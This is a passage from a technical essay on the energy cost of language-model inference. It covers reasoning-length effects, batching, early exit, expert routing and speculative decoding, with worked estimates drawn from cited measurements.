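*EdgeReasoning* (Kubwimana and Huang, 2025) compared that model with the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small Nvidia computer. On 150 multiple-choice questions, the ordinary model used 77.9 joules per question and the reasoning model used 4,205.5, or 54 times as much. The reasoning model also took 57 times as long (143.3 seconds instead of 2.5). Average power was about the same, at 31 watts for the ordinary model and 29 for the reasoning model, so nearly all the extra energy came from the longer running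 time.

Kubwimana and Huang counted tokens in a larger run of 3,000 questions, where the gap was smaller. The ordinary model wrote an average of 63.5 tokens, and the reasoning model wrote 811.1, about 13 times as many. The energy and token figures come from different sets of questions, so dividing one by the other wouldn't give a reliable energy per token.

The unit costs used earlier do give an estimate for the larger run. Let I be the number of tokens in the prompt and O the number in the output. Then

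E = aO + b(IO + O(O − 1)/2)

Here a is the energy per token, excluding the energy to read the results stored from earlier tokens. For this 8-billion-weight model, it is about 656 millijoules for a single request and 18.5 millijoules in a batch of 256. The second term is the energy used by attention, which grows with the number of earlier tokens, and b is the energy to read the stored results for one of them, about 0.0052 millijoules. The prompts in this run had about 340 tokens. The last row of the table adds a much longer answer for comparison.

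| Answer | Single request (J) | Share from stored results | Batch of 256 (J) | Share from stored results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 63.5 tokens | 42 | 0.3% | 1.3 | 10% |
| Reasoning model, 811.1 tokens | 535 | 0.6% | 18 | 17% |
| Long answer, 10,000 tokens | 6,840 | 4% | 465 | 60% |

For a single request, energy is almost proportional to the number of tokens. In measurements on the Jetson, the time between output tokens rose by only 3.1% when the prompt grew from 1 token to about 4,000. When memory is the bottleneck, time rises with the number of bytes read, and the stored results for 4,000 tokens add about 3.3% to the bytes the GPU reads for each new token.

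The ratio is smaller for a larger pair of models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which share an architecture with 671 billion weights. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) lists median measurements from the ML.ENERGY benchmark on Nvidia's B200 of 9.30 watt-hours per query for V3 and 20.9 for R1. R1 used only 2.2 times as much energy, though its answers averaged 11,287 tokens.

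Longer answers also increase the energy needed to train reasoning models, because training includes writing and scoring answers. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the final stages of training took 98,464 kilowatt-hours for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 32B and 5,659 for the ordinary version. The paper attributes the difference to the volume and length of the text and to more training steps. Energy per token was comparable to that of ordinary inference.

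### When energy per token rises too

Many newer models can answer with or without reasoning, depending on a setting in the prompt. The weights stay the same, so comparing the two modes isolates the effect of answer length. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) made this comparison on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Energy per token differed by less than 0.4% between modes:

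- With reasoning: 10,506 tokens × 29.8 joules = 313 kilojoules per problem.
- Without reasoning: 5,991 tokens × 29.8 joules = 178 kilojoules per problem.

On a busy server, energy per token can rise a lot as requests get longer. In the table above, 256 requests that have each reached 10,000 tokens would need about 347 gigabytes for their stored results, more than the memory of an H200 or a B200. The GPU then has to run fewer requests at a time, so each one accounts for a larger share of the energy used to read the weights.

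*Where Do the Joules Go?* measured this with Qwen 3 32B, a model from Alibaba, on a B200:

| | Conversation, no reasoning | Problem solving, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 627 | 7,035 |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Energy per token, batch of 128 (J) | 0.209 | 0.312 |
| Energy per token, largest batch (J) | 0.151 | 0.312 |
| Energy per answer (J) | 95 | 2,192 |

Answers were 11 times as long and each token took about twice as much energy, so the energy per answer was 23 times as high. At equal batch sizes, a token took 1.5 times as much energy because of the extra data for each request. The rest of the increase per token comes from smaller batches.

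The effect also appears within single runs. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) let four reasoning models write up to about 128,000 tokens. The last tokens each took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as those in the first 8,000. As the stored results grew, the number of requests running together fell to 19% to 37% of its initial level, but GPU power stayed at 78% to 94% of its initial level.

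### What longer answers buy

In the Llama pair, the reasoning model was more accurate, at 61.7% compared with 58.3% for the ordinary model, which runs against the idea that better predictors use less energy. The extra accuracy depended on the longer answers. When Kubwimana and Huang cut the reasoning model's answers off at 128 tokens, it got only 37.9% right. When they inserted a short, ready-made thought to make it answer directly, it wrote 183 tokens on average and got 51.0% right, still less than the ordinary model.

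Yang and Armour compared 44 pairs of settings with reasoning off and on, using the same weights and hardware within each pair. Reasoning multiplied energy by 3.7 on average and raised the score across seven tests by a median of 4.5 points. Eight pairs, all from the Qwen family, scored lower with reasoning. Length limits probably explain part of this, because reasoning raised the share of answers that hit the limit from 3% to 17%, and an answer cut off before its conclusion counts as wrong.

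*The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) combines published accuracy on AIME with an energy formula fitted to measurements. It estimates that increasing Qwen3-1.7B's output from 2,048 to 4,063 tokens raises energy from 89 to 299 joules per problem and accuracy from 3% to 14%, so energy per correct answer falls.

Generating more tokens can also take less energy than adding weights for the same gain in accuracy. Jin, Wei and Brooks (2025) found in *The Energy Cost of Reasoning* that extra computation during inference gave a better trade-off between accuracy and energy than a larger model. The advantage was clearest on tasks that need complex reasoning rather than recall.

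Longer answers aren't always more accurate, though. DeepSeek's smallest reasoning model, with 1.5 billion weights, got 38.3% of Kubwimana and Huang's questions right with an average of 740 tokens per answer. When they suppressed its reasoning, it got 41.0% right with 235 tokens and used less energy.

Test scores are also different from the prediction error in step 4, which measures how well a network predicts the next token of real text. Training a model to write long solutions could improve its answers while making it slightly worse at predicting newspaper articles. The results for reasoning models therefore show that useful behaviour can take more energy, but they don't directly show how energy varies with prediction error.

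### Comparing published figures

Published estimates of how much energy reasoning uses vary widely. Fortune (2025) reported that the AI Energy Score project tested 40 open models and found that reasoning used 30 times as much energy on average, about eight times the ratio Yang and Armour found. The two projects used different models and prompts, and AI Energy Score ran one request at a time, while Yang and Armour kept their GPUs fully loaded.

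Batching alone can change measured energy by more than many differences between models do. When Yang and Armour served seven configurations one request at a time on eight H100s, energy per token averaged 6.6 times the level in their main tests, with a range of 2.9 to 18.5 times. They also compared four machines by running a group of mid-sized models with full batches. The models used from about half to 2.2 times as much energy on the other three machines as on the reference machine, which had an Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 card.

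The result also depends on which parts are counted. The GPU in Nvidia's DGX Spark used 0.61 times as much energy as the reference card, but its reading excludes memory, which the card's reading includes. When Yang and Armour counted the Spark's whole chip package, it used 1.03 times as much energy as the card.

Comparisons between models of similar size can also mix several causes. In *MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for German public services, the reasoning model Qwen3 4B used 14.3 times as much energy as Gemma2 2B. The models differ in developer, architecture and size, so the ratio doesn't measure the effect of the weights alone. Commercial services are even harder to compare, because outsiders usually don't know the hardware, the batch size or even the architecture.

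Measurements on one machine with one set of questions are more informative. Yang and Armour found that models ranked in almost the same order by energy use on four machines, with a rank correlation of 0.99. A careful comparison can therefore show reliably that one model uses more energy than another. Attributing the difference to the weights also requires holding the architecture, precision and prompts constant.

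### Stopping partway through the layers

The weights can also change the amount of computation for a single token. In a model with early exit, the program makes a provisional prediction after some of the layers. If the most likely token has a probability above a threshold, such as 90%, the program skips the remaining layers. Suppose a model has 32 layers, and 60% of tokens exit after layer 8 while the rest use all 32. The average token then passes through 17.6 layers, 45% fewer than without early exit.

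A network that has learned the regularities of text can often predict an easy token with high confidence early, so good predictions can save energy. But the program checks only the network's confidence, not whether the prediction is right. For example, if two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first gets a probability of 73%. Tripling the weights of the output layer triples the scores to 6 and 3, which raises that probability to 95%. The token now passes the threshold for exiting early, although the ranking of the candidates hasn't changed. A network that always gives the same word a probability of 99% would also exit at the first opportunity, even though its predictions are usually wrong.

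Batching reduces the saving, much as it does with zeros in activations. If each token has an independent 60% chance of leaving after layer 8, all the tokens in a batch of 8 leave there only 1.7% of the time. The rest of the time, the GPU still has to read the later layers. Later tokens may also need stored results from layers that an earlier token skipped, and the program then has to compute or approximate them.

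### Choosing experts

A mixture-of-experts model has a small layer called a router that chooses which experts process each token. The number of experts per token is usually fixed, so the amount of arithmetic per token doesn't depend on the router's weights. Running only some of the experts saves energy whichever ones the router chooses. *Where Do the Joules Go?* found that a Qwen 3 model with 30 billion weights, about 3 billion of them active for each token, used 3.56 times less energy per token than the dense model with 32 billion.

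The router's choices can still affect how much data the GPU reads. Suppose a layer has 128 experts, each token uses 8 of them, and 16 requests run together. If the router chooses evenly and independently, the batch needs about 82 different experts:

128 × (1 − (1 − 8/128)^16) ≈ 82

If all 16 tokens go to the same 8 experts, the GPU reads about a tenth as much expert data for the same number of multiplications.

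Concentrating the work has the opposite effect when the experts are spread over several GPUs. If one of eight GPUs receives twice the average number of tokens, the layer can take about twice as long, while the other GPUs wait and draw static power. *Where Do the Joules Go?* describes the same kind of waste when GPUs receive texts of very different lengths.

Developers usually train routers to spread tokens evenly among experts, which limits how much energy use can differ between one set of weights and another. Any remaining difference depends on which experts receive the tokens and how the operator has placed those experts, not directly on how well they predict.

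### Drafting tokens with a small model

Speculative decoding is the clearest case in which predictable text takes less energy on an ordinary GPU. A small draft model proposes several tokens, one after another. The large model then checks them all in one pass, so the GPU reads the large model's weights once instead of once per token. The program accepts proposals in order until it rejects one. It then replaces the rejected token with one from the large model and discards the rest. If it accepts them all, the large model adds one more token.

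With sampling, the program accepts each proposal with a probability chosen so that the final text has exactly the same distribution as text from the large model alone. The draft model still changes the energy and running time.

*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) gives the average number of tokens per pass. Let α be the acceptance rate, meaning the chance that the program accepts a proposal, and γ the number of proposals. (This α has nothing to do with switching activity.) The pass always produces one token. It produces a second if the program accepts the first proposal, a third if it accepts the first two, and so on. If every proposal has the same independent chance of acceptance, the average is

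1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

With four proposals and an acceptance rate of 0.8, a pass produces 3.36 tokens on average, of which 2.36 are accepted proposals and one comes from the large model.

Suppose the large model has 8 billion weights and the draft model has 1 billion. With a single request and the same unit energies as before, the draft model's four proposals take 4 × 82 = 328 millijoules. Checking them takes 640 millijoules to read the large model's weights and 80 for the arithmetic on five tokens. The total is 1,048 millijoules per pass, excluding static power and stored results.

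| Acceptance rate | Tokens per pass | Single request (mJ per token) | Batch of 256 (mJ per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draft model | 1 | 656 | 18.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1,048 | 91.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 541 | 47.4 |
| 0.8 | 3.36 | 312 | 27.3 |
| 0.9 | 4.10 | 256 | 22.4 |
| 1 | 5 | 210 | 18.4 |

For a single request, the draft model saves energy once the acceptance rate exceeds about 0.38. In a batch of 256, reading the weights already takes little energy per token, so the arithmetic on rejected proposals uses more energy than the draft model saves, and the total matches decoding without a draft model only if every proposal is accepted.

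*Only Accepted Tokens Count* (2026) tested this with paired energy measurements, with and without a draft model, on the software companies use to serve models. Hardware counters on two GPUs showed that the saving ends when arithmetic replaces memory as the limit on checking proposals. The paper also reports that the treatment of CUDA graphs, an Nvidia feature that launches many small GPU tasks together, can bias the measured saving by up to 39 percentage points on mixture-of-experts models. *Benchmarking the Energy Savings with Speculative Decoding Strategies* (2026) measured energy with one request at a time, the most favourable condition for the method.

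Speed depends on the same factors. *Sequoia* (2024) gives the expected speed-up as the number of tokens per pass divided by γc + 1, where c is the draft model's running time as a fraction of the large model's. If c is one eighth, the example with an acceptance rate of 0.8 runs 2.2 times faster. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculated that, at the same cost per token, an acceptance rate of 0.8 would raise throughput by 66% for Llama 3 70B and double it for Llama 3.1 405B.

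Real acceptance rates are often lower than 80%. *Accelerating PayPal's Commerce Agent with Speculative Decoding* (2026) cites rates of 53% to 82% from early tests on Google's T5-XXL. The rates were higher when the model always chose the most likely token.

### Agreement between models

The calculation of the acceptance rate uses only the two models' probabilities. The program never checks what a human writer would have put next or whether a statement is true. If the large model gives each possible token x a probability p(x) and the draft model gives it q(x), the chance of acceptance is

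Σ min(p(x), q(x))

which measures how far the two distributions overlap.

Suppose only two words can follow a certain phrase, and real text uses each half the time. The large model wrongly gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A draft model with the same error has an acceptance rate of 1, while a draft model that predicts real text perfectly has a rate of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. If every token were like this one, a single request would take 210 millijoules per token with the inaccurate draft model and 312 with the accurate one.

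Swapping one draft model for the other changes the system's energy use but not its architecture, precision or output distribution, which contradicts step 3. *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) accordingly argues that acceptance is a better measure of a draft model's quality than language-modelling ability alone.

*Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) measured how often a model with 7 billion weights accepted tokens drafted by a model with 1 billion. The entropy column shows how uncertain the larger model was about the next token.

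| Type of text | Acceptance rate | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.565 | 1.25 |
| Code | 0.538 | 0.89 |
| Reasoning | 0.532 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics | 0.518 | 1.15 |

The large model's predictions were least certain for chat, but chat had the highest acceptance rate. This is possible because two models can assign similar probabilities to several plausible words. The result is modest evidence that acceptance doesn't simply follow predictability, since the differences between the rates are small and the comparison used only one pair of models.

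The two models usually agree because both have learned the same regularities from similar text, so speculative decoding is an exception to the idea that prediction can't save energy on a GPU. But pressure to save energy would favor any agreement between the models, even if they agreed only because both always produced the same word. The theorem of Still and colleagues doesn't account for the saving. At an acceptance rate of 0.8, the estimated saving for a single request is 0.34 joules per token, about 7 × 10^18 times the most energy that nonpredictive memory of one token could require.

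Improving the large model's predictions can raise energy use. Suppose both models start with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 in the two-word example, and further training moves the large model to the correct values of 0.5 and 0.5. If the draft model stays the same, the acceptance rate falls from 1 to 0.8, and the energy per token rises from 210 to 312 millijoules.
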